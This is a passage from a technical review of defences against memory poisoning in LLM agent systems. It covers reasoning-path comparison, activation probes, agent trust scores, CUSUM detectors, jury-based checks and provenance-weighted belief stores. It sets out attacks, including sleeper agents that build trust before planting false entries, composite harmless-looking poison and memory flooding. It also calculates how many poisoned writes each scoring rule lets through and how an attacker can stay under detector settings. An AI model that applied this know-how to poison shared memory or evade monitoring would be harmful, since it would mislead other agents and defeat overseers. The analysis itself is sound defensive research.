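Here α is the false-alarm rate that the operator aims for, and N is the number of harmless examples used to set the threshold. The bound comes from split conformal prediction, which ranks a new score among the scores of known harmless examples. Suppose the operator scores 99 harmless batches and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. A new harmless batch from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. The term 1/(N + 1) allows for the coarseness of a ranking with few examples. With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the bound is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 0.082.

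This reasoning holds for any number of examples, any distribution of scores and any model that produces them, so an operator who switches to another LLM only has to recalibrate. It requires the calibration batches and the later harmless batches to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A company that starts a new line of business will break this condition because its new notes will not resemble the old ones. The calibration examples must also be free of poison, since high-scoring poison among them would raise the threshold and let similar entries through.

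The bound applies to the average false-alarm rate across all harmless batches, so one team's notes could set off false alarms at a rate far above 8.2% if other teams' rates were lower. The bound also doesn't constrain recall, since a detector that never flagged anything would satisfy it. Where poison is rare, a false-alarm rate of 8.2% still means that most alarms are false, as with the text screens.

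The structural tier works only when several entries have something in common. In the supplier example, the account number is in a single note that the company's own research agent wrote during ordinary work, so the note's metadata would look normal. An attacker could also spread the writing over weeks and many accounts. Some legitimate work looks coordinated, such as a nightly job that writes 40 notes in a minute.

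### Comparing what memories lead to

A poisoned entry can look reasonable until an agent applies it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, give the example of a note telling an email agent always to prioritise urgent-looking messages. This is sensible on most days, but it also moves a phishing email to the top of the list. Their detector therefore judges a memory by the reasoning it leads to:

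1. A search returns several memories for the current request, four in the main tests.
2. For each memory separately, the model explains how that memory bears on the request.
3. The detector reduces each explanation to a chain of things and relations, which Wei and colleagues call a reasoning path.
4. It scores how far each path departs from the others and drops any memory whose score exceeds a threshold.
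5. It saves the rejected paths as "lessons". Before the agent acts, it compares its plan with the lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one of them.

Wei and colleagues tested this against AgentPoison on a hospital records agent and on an agent that answers general questions. They used two language models and two retrieval methods, DPR and REALM. Each cell below shows the figure without the defence, then the figure with it.

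| Agent, model and retrieval method | Poison retrieved | Attack successful at the end | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% / 2.1% | 100% / 36.2% | 83.0% / 71.3% |
| Hospital, Llama 8B, DPR | 100% / 2.1% | 100% / 36.2% | 62.5% / 63.8% |
| Hospital, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% / 2.1% | 100% / 12.8% | 76.6% / 75.1% |
| Hospital, Llama 8B, REALM | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6.4% | 48.9% / 39.2% |
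| General, GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 20.0% / 2.0% | 36.0% / 23.3% | 63.0% / 76.7% |
| General, Llama 8B, DPR | 37.5% / 0% | 48.1% / 42.9% | 51.9% / 66.0% |
| General, GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 25.0% / 5.9% | 28.2% / 18.0% | 71.1% / 77.3% |
| General, Llama 8B, REALM | 31.6% / 17.9% | 53.8% / 34.4% | 59.5% / 54.2% |

The ICML abstract of *A-MemGuard* claims that it reduces attack success by over 95% with minimal loss of utility. In the paper's table, only retrieval rates fall that far, and not in every row. Final attack success rates fall by 64 to 94% for the hospital agent and by 11 to 36% for the general agent. The change in accuracy on ordinary tasks ranges from a 14-point gain to a 12-point loss.

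The final rates are also hard to interpret because they may include failures that the poison didn't cause. Without the defence, the hospital agent on Llama and REALM adopted the attacker's reasoning in 8.5% of tests, yet the attack counted as successful in every test.

Against MINJA, the defence reduced attack success from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% on Llama. Using an LLM to audit entries individually reduced the rates only to 57% and 60%. Wei and colleagues also tested the defence on a team of agents injected with misinformation. The team completed 80% of its tasks with no defence, 95% with this one, and 90% with a perplexity filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. The advantage over this much simpler method was therefore small in that test.

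The comparison works better with more memories. In one hospital configuration, attack success fell from 42% with two retrieved memories to 4% with eight, while accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 47% to 66%. In contrast, Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found that retrieving more entries made MINJA more successful against an agent that made no such comparison. But the model must generate another explanation for each extra memory, which adds computation to every request.

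All of this relies on most of the memories being harmless. Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the store is malicious, but the majority that matters is among the four memories that the search returns. Three well-targeted malicious entries can form that majority even if the store holds thousands of harmless ones. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the store with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus. According to that paper, A-MemGuard works against low-volume injection but fails against this attack.

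Comparison also cannot check a memory when there is nothing to compare it to. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on how agents form memories, includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips validation when the input is a single record, because there is no consensus to compute. A supplier's account number, for example, would often be the only record on its subject.

Torres and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that the method can't be applied to stores of plain facts because these offer no comparable reasoning paths. A record of a past task shows how to get from a request to an action, and similar tasks give similar records. A supplier's account number contains no such steps. The model could still write an explanation around it, but the other retrieved notes might concern delivery dates or a contact person, which neither support nor contradict the number. If an older note gives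 a different number, the detector has two conflicting paths and no majority. Torres and colleagues did not test this argument. The defence's weaker final results on general questions are consistent with it, though the table doesn't rule out other explanations.

### An evidence graph for several agents

Where agents share a store, a detector can also compare an entry with the history of the agent that wrote it. *Memory Poisoning Propagation and Repair Mechanism in Multi-Agent Collaborative Environments* (2026), a preprint without peer review, gives each entry a credibility score:

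C = λ₁ · Sim + λ₂ · H + λ₃ · Conf

Sim is the average similarity between the entry and the same agent's earlier memories. H measures how stable the agent's behaviour was over its last 100 tasks, and Conf is high when the entry conflicts little with a graph of known facts. The λs are weights. The system uses these scores to connect the agents' memories in a weighted graph called the evidence graph.

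A second component learns to separate harmless from suspicious entries by contrastive learning. During training, it sees pairs of entries and adjusts their vectors. It moves two versions of the same trusted entry closer together, and moves an entry away from others that look similar but imply a contradictory action. This second type of pair is useful because it discourages the detector from relying on the subject of an entry alone. The system then combines the two components into a probability of poisoning:

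P = 0.6 · C + 0.4 · (output of the learned classifier)

As printed, the formula rates more credible entries as more suspicious. The intended term is presumably 1 − C, but there is some doubt about which version the experiments used.

The tests used simulated robots in 60 scenarios, with four to eight agents in each. They produced 213,684 memory records, and the researchers injected 12,000 poisoned ones. The detector had an AUROC of 0.94. With detection and repair together, the rate of wrong actions fell from 15.6% to 2.3%, and the spread of poison between agents fell by 78.1% on average. However, the records had fixed fields for the robot's state, action and outcome, which offer much more structure to compare than free-text notes in an office.

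Another weakness of the credibility score is that it favours entries that resemble an agent's earlier ones. An honest agent therefore loses credibility when it turns to a new subject, while an agent that writes honestly for 100 tasks and then plants a false entry on a familiar subject loses very little.

### Reading the model's activations

When a language model reads a text, each layer converts the text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. It can detect a pattern in how the model processes a text even when the model's reply looks normal.

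Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes to recognise documents containing attacks meant to plant a false memory. The labels applied to the documents themselves, before any agent had stored anything from them. The training data came from 125 documents, each used once unaltered, once with an attack at the end and once with an attack at a random position. The researchers ran every version through a model, averaged the activations at each layer, and trained several kinds of classifier to tell altered from unaltered documents. They did this for six open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families.

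With the most successful method, single-layer probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the model. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, achieved 0.88 to 0.97. Probes generally worked best on the middle and later layers. The position of the attack in the document hardly mattered.

The evaluation may somewhat overstate the probes' performance. Pulipaka and colleagues used stratified cross-validation, which keeps the proportion of altered documents the same in training and test data. This alone does not prevent different versions of the same document from appearing in both sets. The probe could then benefit from having been trained on nearly the same text. The published AUROC values also do not show how many false alarms the probes would raise at a threshold suitable for daily use.

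Probes can detect an attack even when it fails. GPT-OSS-20B never stored the attacker's memory in these tests, yet probes on it reached an AUROC of 0.98. This mostly helps defenders, since the same document might succeed against another agent. But the probes learned to recognise documents that ask the model to save something. They did not learn to recognise a supplier's web page that gives a false account number without such a request, or the note that an agent later makes of that page.

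Probes trained on one model did not work directly on another. When Pulipaka and colleagues described both models' activations by their main directions of variation, a transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.54, no better than guessing. When they first rotated one model's activations to best fit the other's, the AUROC rose to between 0.74 and 0.85. A probe trained on the target model itself scored 0.77 to 0.88 in this comparison, so most of the signal transferred. This suggests that different models process such attacks in partly similar ways.

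Computing the rotation, however, requires activations from both models. Companies that use GPT-5.5 or Claude through a paid interface receive only text, so they cannot train a probe on these models or transfer one to them. The models' developers could, but everyone else would have to run each document through an open model first and apply the probe there.

A company that is going to run an open model anyway could ask that model whether the document contains an attack. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested this, using 20 attack templates. Gemma-4-26B detected at least 99.9% of the attacks with no false alarms, and in most cases also located the passage to remove. Many of the templates were blatant, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and they differed from the attacks in the probe experiment. The results therefore don't show which method is better, but they weaken the case for probes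 where reading the text is enough to detect an attack.

### Entries that mislead only together

*MemIncept* presents an attack in which every planted entry looks harmless. The attacker sends an agent several ordinary-looking queries, which the agent saves as separate records. A search program selects the queries so that their records together lead the agent to the attacker's chosen outcome, and each record is similar enough to the victim's likely queries to be retrieved. The paper reports that such sets succeed about as often as openly malicious entries and much more often than single records, and that automated filters and human reviewers rarely flag them.

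The split cases in the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, such as the three messages about a new server, work similarly. A judge that examines these entries one at a time may be right to pass each of them, because they are harmful only in combination.

Comparison helps only if it covers the right entries. If most of the retrieved memories are planted, a consensus check could reject a genuine memory for differing from them. A metadata check might catch the planted set if a few accounts wrote it within a short time. *MemIncept* calls for defences that examine how memories interact. In a store of 1,000 entries, this would mean checking 499,500 pairs, or about 166 million groups of three. Checking at retrieval is much more practical, since 15 entries form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three.

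## Scoring an agent by its record

When several agents write to one memory store, a system can judge the agents as well as their entries. It records how each agent's past entries turned out, computes a trust score from that record, and stops accepting entries from any agent whose score falls below a threshold. Because this check doesn't depend on the wording of a new entry, it could block a plainly worded false statement that a text screen would pass.

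The hardest opponent for such a score is a sleeper agent, which writes honestly until the system trusts it and then writes poisoned entries. (Elsewhere the term often means a model with a backdoor trained into its weights.)

### The Beta model

Many trust scores use a model that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online marketplaces such as eBay, where buyers have to decide whether to pay a stranger. Applied to memory, it assumes that each entry an agent writes is good with some probability p, which the system doesn't know. The system describes its initial uncertainty about p by a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

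p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The numbers a and b determine the shape. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every value of p is equally likely, while Beta(2, 1) favours high values. Suppose the agent now writes g good entries and h bad ones. For a given p, the probability of this record is proportional to p^g · (1 − p)^h. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions:

p^(a + g − 1) · (1 − p)^(b + h − 1)

This is another Beta distribution, with parameters a + g and b + h, so the system only has to count good and bad events. The trust score is the mean of the distribution:

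T = (a + g) / (a + b + g + h)

Jøsang and Ismail start from Beta(1, 1). After seven good events and one bad one, their score is 8/10, or 0.8.

The mean does not reflect the amount of evidence. An agent with one good and one bad entry scores 0.5, and so does an agent with 100 of each. The standard deviation of the distribution is 0.22 in the first case and 0.035 in the second, but a system that compares only the mean with a threshold treats the two agents alike.

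A more serious limitation is that the Beta model treats p as constant. As ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out, this assumes that an agent's behaviour follows the same probability distribution at all times. A sleeper agent breaks this assumption on purpose. Jøsang and Ismail knew of people doing the same. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, but the buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had earned through honest sales and by rating each other.

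### SuperLocalMemory

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents an open-source memory store that runs on the user's own machine and gives each agent a trust score. For each entry, the store records which agent wrote it, through which protocol, the agent's trust score at the time, and all later changes. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete entries.

The paper contains two different rules for the score. In its description of the system, every agent starts at 1.0, and each signal about its behaviour adds or subtracts an amount δ:

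T(new) = T(old) + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here n is the number of signals the agent has accumulated. A consistent write adds 0.01, a recalled entry that proves correct adds 0.015, and a low error rate adds 0.02. A write that contradicts other entries subtracts 0.02, an abnormal burst of writes subtracts 0.025, and flagged content subtracts 0.03. The divisor reduces the effect of later signals, so a penalty has half its initial effect after 100 signals and one eleventh after 1,000.

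The tests, however, use the Beta model with a Beta(2, 1) prior, so agents start at 0.667. Bhardwaj does not reconcile this with the other rule. Anyone installing the software should check the released code to see which one it applies, because the two rules respond very differently to a sleeper.

The tests simulated 10 agents per scenario, each performing 200 operations.

| Scenario | Honest score | Attacker's final score |
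|---|---|---|
| Ten honest agents | 0.945 | none present |
| Nine honest agents and one that poisons from the start | 0.946 | 0.048 |
| Sleeper: 100 honest operations, then contradictory entries | 0.902 | 0.249 |

The sleeper fell below the threshold, and no honest agent did. But these scores cannot come from counting each operation as one event, because an honest agent would then finish at 202/203, or 0.995, and the sleeper would finish well above the threshold at 102/203, or 0.502.

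The simulation must therefore have used other weights, which the paper does not state. Weights of about 0.08 for each good event and about 0.19 for each bad one would reproduce the scores of the honest agents and the constant poisoner. They would also leave the sleeper at 0.32, just above the threshold. Whether the system blocks the sleeper depends on details that the paper leaves out.

The reported scores still allow an estimate of how much poison got in. In the Beta model, 1/T rises by the same amount with every bad event if all bad events have the same weight. In the sleeper test, 1/T rose from 1.11 to 4.02 over 100 poisoned writes. It would have passed 3.33, which corresponds to the blocking threshold of T = 0.3, at about the 77th write. By that estimate, the store had accepted roughly three-quarters of the poison before the block took effect.

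Blocking an agent does not affect the poisoned entries it has already stored. Bhardwaj notes that trust scores do not yet affect search ranking, so other agents would retrieve these entries as readily as before. However, an administrator can use the record of who wrote each entry to find everything the blocked agent stored.

### How much poison a good record buys

Nobody has measured how many poisoned entries a sleeper can write before such a system blocks it, but simple arithmetic gives the number. Assume for now that the system recognises every poisoned write as bad. In the Beta model, with a blocking threshold θ, the score is too low once

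h > (a + g) · (1 − θ)/θ − b

For a Beta(2, 1) prior, 100 honest writes and a threshold of 0.3, the right-hand side is 102 × 7/3 − 1 = 237. The sleeper can therefore write 238 poisoned entries, the last of which takes its score below 0.3. Each additional honest write allows about 2.3 more poisoned entries, so 1,000 honest writes allow 2,338. An agent with no history can write only four.

Under the additive rule, the sleeper has to lose 0.7 points. Suppose that each honest operation produces one signal, that the score cannot exceed 1.0, and that each poisoned write costs the 0.02 for a contradiction. After n signals, m such penalties reduce the score by approximately

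2 · ln(1 + m/(100 + n))

Setting this equal to 0.7 gives m ≈ 0.42 · (100 + n). The sleeper can write about 42 poisoned entries if it has no history, 84 after 100 honest operations and 461 after 1,000. Even if every poisoned write received the largest penalty, the 0.03 for flagged content, the limits would be 27, 53 and 289.

Bhardwaj includes the divisor to keep scores stable, but it protects a sleeper agent's score as much as an honest agent's. The additive rule also allows slow poisoning. Two consistent writes raise the score by 0.02 and one contradictory write lowers it by 0.02, so an agent that poisons every third entry stays near 1.0 indefinitely.

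The starting score also matters, because agents are easy to create. Jøsang and Ismail warn that a dishonest trader can escape a bad record by changing name. Under the additive rule, an attacker who can register new agents gets 42 poisoned entries from each one without doing any honest work. A low starting score would prevent this, but every new honest agent would then have to earn write access.

### Making the score react faster

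The simplest remedy is a higher threshold. Raising it to 0.8 cuts the number of poisoned writes an agent can make after 100 honest ones from 238 to 25. But new agents start at 0.667 in this model, so the system would need another way to assess their first entries.

Heavier penalties have a similar effect. If each bad event counts ten times, the sleeper can write 24 poisoned entries. In the long run, an agent whose entries are bad at a rate q scores (1 − q)/(1 − q + 10q), which is below 0.3 only if q is above 19%. A threshold of 0.81 with unit counts gives the same cutoff. The tenfold penalty is harsh on new agents, since a single bad event, which may be a false alarm, lowers their score from 0.667 to 0.15.

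Neither change removes the advantage of a long history. Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding a new event, the system multiplies the old counts by λ:

g(new) = λ · g(old) + (1 if the event is good, otherwise 0)

The count of bad events works in the same way. With λ = 0.95, the good count can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, however long the agent has been honest. The sleeper can now write 28 poisoned entries, whether it was honest for 100 writes or for 1,000. (The number would be 24 if the prior faded along with the counts, but in the original scheme it does not.)

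The system forgets bad behaviour just as quickly. One good event lifts the sleeper's score from just below 0.3 back to 0.33, and 48 good events lift it to 0.9. Without forgetting, the sleeper would need 2,049 good events to get from its blocking point to 0.9. A blocked agent may well be able to produce good events, because SuperLocalMemory blocks it only from writing and deleting, and an agent also gains trust when someone verifies an entry it recalled.

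Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving more weight to feedback on high-value transactions, so that nobody can build up a reputation on trivial ones. Suppose a routine note counts as 0.1 and a note with bank details as 10. After 100 routine notes, the sleeper's score is 12/13. Three false bank details reduce it to 12/43, or 0.28. Setting these weights seems a good use of an administrator's time, since most companies have a limited number of sensitive subjects, but the administrator has to think of those subjects before the attacker does.

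Under all of these scoring methods, an agent can keep an acceptable score by mixing poisoned writes with honest ones. With unit counts, an agent that poisons one write in ten settles at a score of 0.9. Over 1,000 writes it stores 100 poisoned entries, and its score never approaches 0.3. Even with the tenfold penalty, its score settles at 0.47.

A change detector looks for a rise in the rate of bad writes instead of averaging over the whole record. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Suppose that entries from honest agents contradict the store 2% of the time, and that the operator wants to detect an agent whose rate has risen to 30%. The detector adds a number to a running total after each write:

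- If the write contradicts the store, it adds ln(0.30/0.02) = 2.71.
- If not, it adds ln(0.70/0.98) = −0.34.
- If the total falls below zero, it resets it to zero.

The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches 6.9. An honest agent's total stays near zero. The total cannot fall below zero, so a sleeper cannot use earlier good behaviour to offset later poisoned writes. Once 30% of the agent's writes are contradictory, the total rises by 0.3 × 2.71 − 0.7 × 0.34 ≈ 0.58 per write on average, which triggers the alarm after about 12 writes, three or four of them poisoned. If the sleeper writes only poison, the alarm comes after three writes.

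The threshold of 6.9 is roughly the natural logarithm of 1,000. For this kind of detector, that guarantees an average of at least about 1,000 honest writes between false alarms. Ten agents that each write 100 entries a day could still cause one false alarm a day. The guarantee depends on the 2% rate being right. An agent that tracks prices or staff changes will contradict old entries far more often than that, so the operator would have to estimate a rate for each agent.

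The table compares how the rules handle a sleeper that switches to writing only poison and an agent that poisons every tenth write. The figures are calculated and assume that the system recognises every poisoned write.

| Rule | Poisoned writes after 100 honest ones | After 1,000 honest ones | Agent that poisons every tenth write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rule, 0.02 per contradiction | 84 | 461 | Stays near 1.0 |
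| Beta(2, 1), threshold 0.3 | 238 | 2,338 | Settles at 0.90 |
| The same, threshold 0.8 | 25 | 250 | Settles at 0.90 |
| Threshold 0.3, tenfold penalty | 24 | 234 | Settles at 0.47 |
| Threshold 0.3, forgetting factor 0.95 | 28 | 28 | Settles at about 0.87 |
| CUSUM set for an attack rate of 30% | 3 | 3 | Total returns to zero each time |
| CUSUM set for an attack rate of 10% | 5 | 5 | Alarm at the eighth poisoned write |

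CUSUM does best by a wide margin, but an attacker who knows the settings can stay just under them. With the detector set for 30%, nine honest writes after each poisoned one bring the total back to zero. If the operator sets it for 10% instead, the attacker can poison one write in 50, which looks the same as the honest rate. This slows the attack, but an attacker who wants to change one bank account number needs only one successful write, and no rule in the table reacts to a single poisoned write.

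### Recognising a bad write

The calculations so far assume that the system recognises every bad write. If it recognises only a share r of the poisoned writes and counts the rest as good, an agent that writes nothing but poison has a long-run score of 1 − r in the Beta model with unit counts. With a threshold of 0.3, the system blocks this agent only if r is above 0.7. At the 83.2% recall that the Aegis screen achieved on indirect injections, an agent with 100 honest writes could make about 539 poisoned ones before being blocked, instead of 238. Each of the 360 false statements that Aegis let through would have raised its writer's score.

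SuperLocalMemory relies mainly on contradictions and abnormal patterns of writing. It makes no LLM calls, and Bhardwaj does not explain how it recognises that two notes contradict each other. The simulation barely tests this, because the attacking agents produce contradictory content by design. The results therefore show how the score responds to poison the system has recognised, but not how much poison it would recognise in practice.

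Penalties for contradictions can also fall on the wrong agent. If a sleeper has already stored a false account number, the honest agent that later records the true one gets the penalty. An attacker could exploit this to lower another agent's score by planting false facts on subjects that agent will soon write about. Some attacks avoid penalties altogether, such as when an insider completes its tasks successfully but leaves poisoned records behind.

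In other systems, agents rate one another's work. This gives attackers the opportunity the eBay sellers used, since two malicious agents can praise each other. Jøsang and Ismail reduce the weight of each rating according to the rater's own record. If a rater has R good and S bad marks, and gives another agent g good and h bad marks, the good ones count as

2Rg / ((S + 2)(g + h + 2) + 2R)

Ten good marks count as 160/40 = 4 if the rater has eight good marks and no bad ones, and as zero if the rater has no good marks. This stops an attacker from raising scores by creating many new agents that vouch for each other, but two sleepers with long honest records can still raise each other's scores.

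Finally, a trust score rates the agent that wrote the entry, which may not be the source of the poison. If someone discovers the false account number in the supplier example, the honest research agent gets one bad mark among hundreds of good ones, and the altered web page isn't marked down at all. A separate method, which also uses Bayesian updating, scores individual facts and their sources.

### DynaTrust

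*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses other agents to decide what counts as bad. It protects teams of agents against sleeper agents by checking the instructions they send each other. It does not check entries in a memory store, so its results are only indirect evidence about memory poisoning.

A small, fast model first classifies each instruction as harmless, ambiguous or harmful. Harmless instructions go through. For the others, the system selects a jury of agents whose roles fit the subject and whose trust scores are high enough. Each juror estimates the risk on a scale from 0 to 1 and states its confidence. An estimate above a strict cut-off, for example 0.85, counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust score times its stated confidence:

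Risk = (total weight of "harmful" votes) / (total weight of all votes)

Suppose a juror with trust 0.9 and confidence 0.9 votes "harmful". Two others, with trust 0.8 and 0.6 and confidence 0.5 each, vote "harmless". The weights are 0.81, 0.40 and 0.30, so the risk is 0.81/1.51, or 0.54. A simple majority would have passed the instruction. (These figures are invented.)

The verdict then updates the sender's Beta distribution. A safe instruction adds ω to a, and an unsafe one adds ω × Ψ to b. The factor ω is larger for more critical tasks, and the penalty factor Ψ is much larger than 1. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts the sender's connections to the other agents and starts a replica. The replica has the same role and abilities, but a clean trust score and none of the old agent's memory.

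Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on four frameworks for teams of coding agents, each running on five models. The workload had five ordinary programming tasks for every attack trigger. DynaTrust stopped 92.4% of the attacks, compared with 48.7% for an earlier defence, AgentShield. DynaTrust wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless tasks, and the teams completed 84.9% of their ordinary work, against 85.4% without a defence. A version that isolated an agent after a single failed check stopped slightly more attacks, 94.8%, but flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks and reduced completed work to 66.5%. Gradual scores therefore spare honest agents that make occasional mistakes.

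The researchers also switched off parts of the system. Averaging their results over the 20 combinations of framework and model gives the following:

| Version | Attacks stopped | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier only | 7% | 1% |
| Jury only | 41% | 15% |
| Everything except trust updates | 80% | 7% |
| Full system | 92% | 2% |

The trust record raised the share of attacks stopped by 12 percentage points and cut false alarms by about two-thirds, but most of the protection did not depend on it.

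In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper's score first dropped sharply at turn 7, recovered a little, and dropped again at turn 34. The system isolated the agent only at turn 69, when the score reached 0.226. Li and colleagues present this tolerance as an advantage. It may be one for a team that checks each instruction separately, since the jury can block individual attacks in the meantime. But in a memory store, every attack the jury missed during those turns would remain as an entry.

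The recovery step also works less well with a shared store. In DynaTrust each agent has its own memory, so discarding that memory removes whatever corrupted the agent. If the corruption came from a store that the whole team uses, the replica will read the same entry and may behave the same way, now with a clean record.

A high trust score gives an agent's vote more weight on the jury, so a sleeper that has behaved well also gains influence over verdicts on other agents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group could dominate the experts on a subject and approve each other's instructions. The test attacks were also fairly obvious, because a model generated the malicious instructions and code from AdvBench, a collection of overtly harmful requests. A juror can recognise these without checking any facts, but a jury can't tell that an account number is false unless one of its members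 knows the true one.

### Trust from a warm-up test

An operator can avoid the problem of recognition by asking questions whose answers it already knows. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* on groups of agents that discuss multiple-choice questions over ten rounds. One malicious agent keeps arguing for a wrong answer. In one defence, all agents first answer 10 warm-up questions, and the operator gives each agent a trust weight equal to the square of its accuracy. An agent that answers 80% correctly gets 0.64. The operator attaches the weights to the agents' messages and tells the recipients to rely on the weights more than on a simple majority. The weights do not change after the warm-up.

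Another defence has no warm-up. Every agent starts with a weight of 0.5, and the operator updates the weights on a random 20% of the real questions, so the attacker cannot predict the checks. A third version combines the warm-up with the random checks.

The attack success rate here is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. It covers only questions that the whole honest group answers correctly when no attacker is present. A "static" attacker argues for wrong answers from the start, while an "adaptive" one answers the warm-up questions correctly and then attacks.

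| Model | No trust weights, static | Random checks, static | Warm-up, static | Warm-up, adaptive | Warm-up and random checks, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Frozen trust was the best defence against the static attacker, or tied for best, on every model. But it was much worse than having no trust weights when the attacker was adaptive. On GPT-OSS-120B, attack success rose from 9% to 95%. The adaptive attacker can answer all 10 warm-up questions correctly and earn a weight of 1.0, while an honest agent that misses one gets 0.81. The system then tells the honest agents to rely most on the attacker.

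Random checks after the warm-up undo part of the damage. Abedini and colleagues conclude that continued updates eventually detect the attacker, and the rates did fall sharply on all five models. But on GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 they remained above the rate with no trust weights, so an operator who expects adaptive attackers would have done better there without trust scores. The comparison covers only one type of attacker, which was instructed to be highly stubborn and persuasive.

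DynaTrust differs from the warm-up mainly in that it keeps collecting evidence. It updates its scores with every audited instruction, so a sleeper's later behaviour counts heavily. However, its evidence is the opinion of other models, which can be wrong. The warm-up provides reliable evidence, but only about a period in which a sleeper behaves well anyway. Random checks with known answers provide reliable evidence throughout, but they require preparing questions for as long as the system runs.

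For a memory store, an operator could plant tasks whose correct results it knows and compare the notes that agents save against those results. If it checks a random 20% of writes, a sleeper stores four poisoned entries on average before one is checked, however long it has been honest. This is close to what CUSUM achieves, and it doesn't depend on contradictions. But the operator can only check facts it already has. Abedini and colleagues raise the possibility of an attacker who answers honestly on everything the test questions cover and lies only about a few other decisions. For example, a sleeper that wants to redirect one supplier's payments can answer every question about other suppliers correctly.

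## Weighing an entry by where it came from

In the supplier example, the research agent took the penalty for a false account number that it had accurately copied from a web page. A memory system can avoid this by rating the channel the content came through instead of the agent that stored it. When an agent stores an entry, the system attaches an origin label, a trust class that depends only on how the content arrived. An employee's typed instruction might get a high class and text from a web page a low one.

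An entry's label reflects where it came from, not whether its content is true. Karunanidhi notes that an untrusted entry may be accurate and a trusted one may be wrong. This limits how useful labels are for detection, but a system can assign them without knowing what is true.

The system can then use the label as a weight. If entries disagree about a fact, it can calculate which value is most probable, giving more weight to trusted entries. Or it can keep every entry and rank the trusted ones higher in search results. Both methods need correct labels, so an attacker can defeat them by passing a false statement through a trusted tool. The results below hold only where that has not happened.

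### A probability for each value

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) presents Nous, a memory that stores probabilities instead of notes. For each attribute of a person or thing, Nous lists the possible values and their probabilities. For example, it might list a supplier's account number as A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2.

When the agent reads a new statement, an LLM extracts the value it asserts, and Nous treats this as an observation with a reliability r, the assumed probability that the statement is correct. If the list contains n values, Bayes' rule works as follows:

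- Multiply the probability of the asserted value by r.
- Multiply the probability of every other value by (1 − r)/(n − 1).
- Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a new statement gives the account as B. With r = 0.9, B gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and A gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so B's probability after rescaling is 0.69. With r = 0.6, B gets 0.12 and A gets 0.32, so B rises only to 0.27 and A remains the preferred value. The Beta model for agents uses the same rule to estimate how often an agent is right, whereas Nous uses it to estimate which value of a fact is right.

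On ordinary conversations, the Bayesian update did not clearly improve Nous's answers. Singh ran Nous on 385 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations between two people, then replaced the update with a rule that always keeps the newest value. When a language model graded the answers, the simple rule scored 72.5 and the full system 69.6. On word overlap with the reference answer, a stricter measure, the simple rule scored 36.3 and the full system 36.8.

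LoCoMo rarely contains contradictory statements, so the update had little to resolve. Nous also gave every observation the same r, normally 0.99. At that setting, a single further observation of any value with a probability above about 1% makes it the preferred value, so the system mostly follows the latest statement. In a simulation with contradictory observations, Bayesian updating with a constant r found the current value 67.1% of the time, compared with 73.5% for keeping the newest value. When r reflected each source's actual trustworthiness, updating scored 100% and keeping the newest value scored 74.3%.

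Singh then had an LLM estimate r from the wording of each statement. Estimates averaged 0.95 for confident statements, with words such as "confirmed", and 0.23 for hedged ones, with phrases such as "I think". The test used 60 invented scenarios of five types. In each, someone makes several statements about a fact, some of them false, and the system has to give the current value.

| Type of scenario | Newest value | Most frequent value | LLM that reads every statement | Nous with estimated r |
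|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact, with noise | 42% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Reliable and unreliable statements conflict | 25% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Clean change | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Recent change | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of these four | 67% | 46% | 90% | 100% |
| True value hedged, false one asserted | 42% | 50% | 17% | 0% |

The first four types are built so that confident speakers are right. The 100% score therefore shows that the update works when r is accurate, but it isn't evidence that confidence is a good guide to truth in real conversations. Singh included the fifth type as a check, expecting Nous to lose, and Nous gave the wrong answer every time.

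### The lower of two numbers

An attacker who controls the wording can turn any scenario into one of the fifth type. Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", and the LLM rated their reliability at 0.96 on average, compared with 0.25 for hedged versions. Because Singh wrote both the statements and the rating prompt, the test shows that this signal can be forged, but not how other trust scorers would perform.

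The solution in Nous is to give each channel a ceiling:

r = min(provenance, content)

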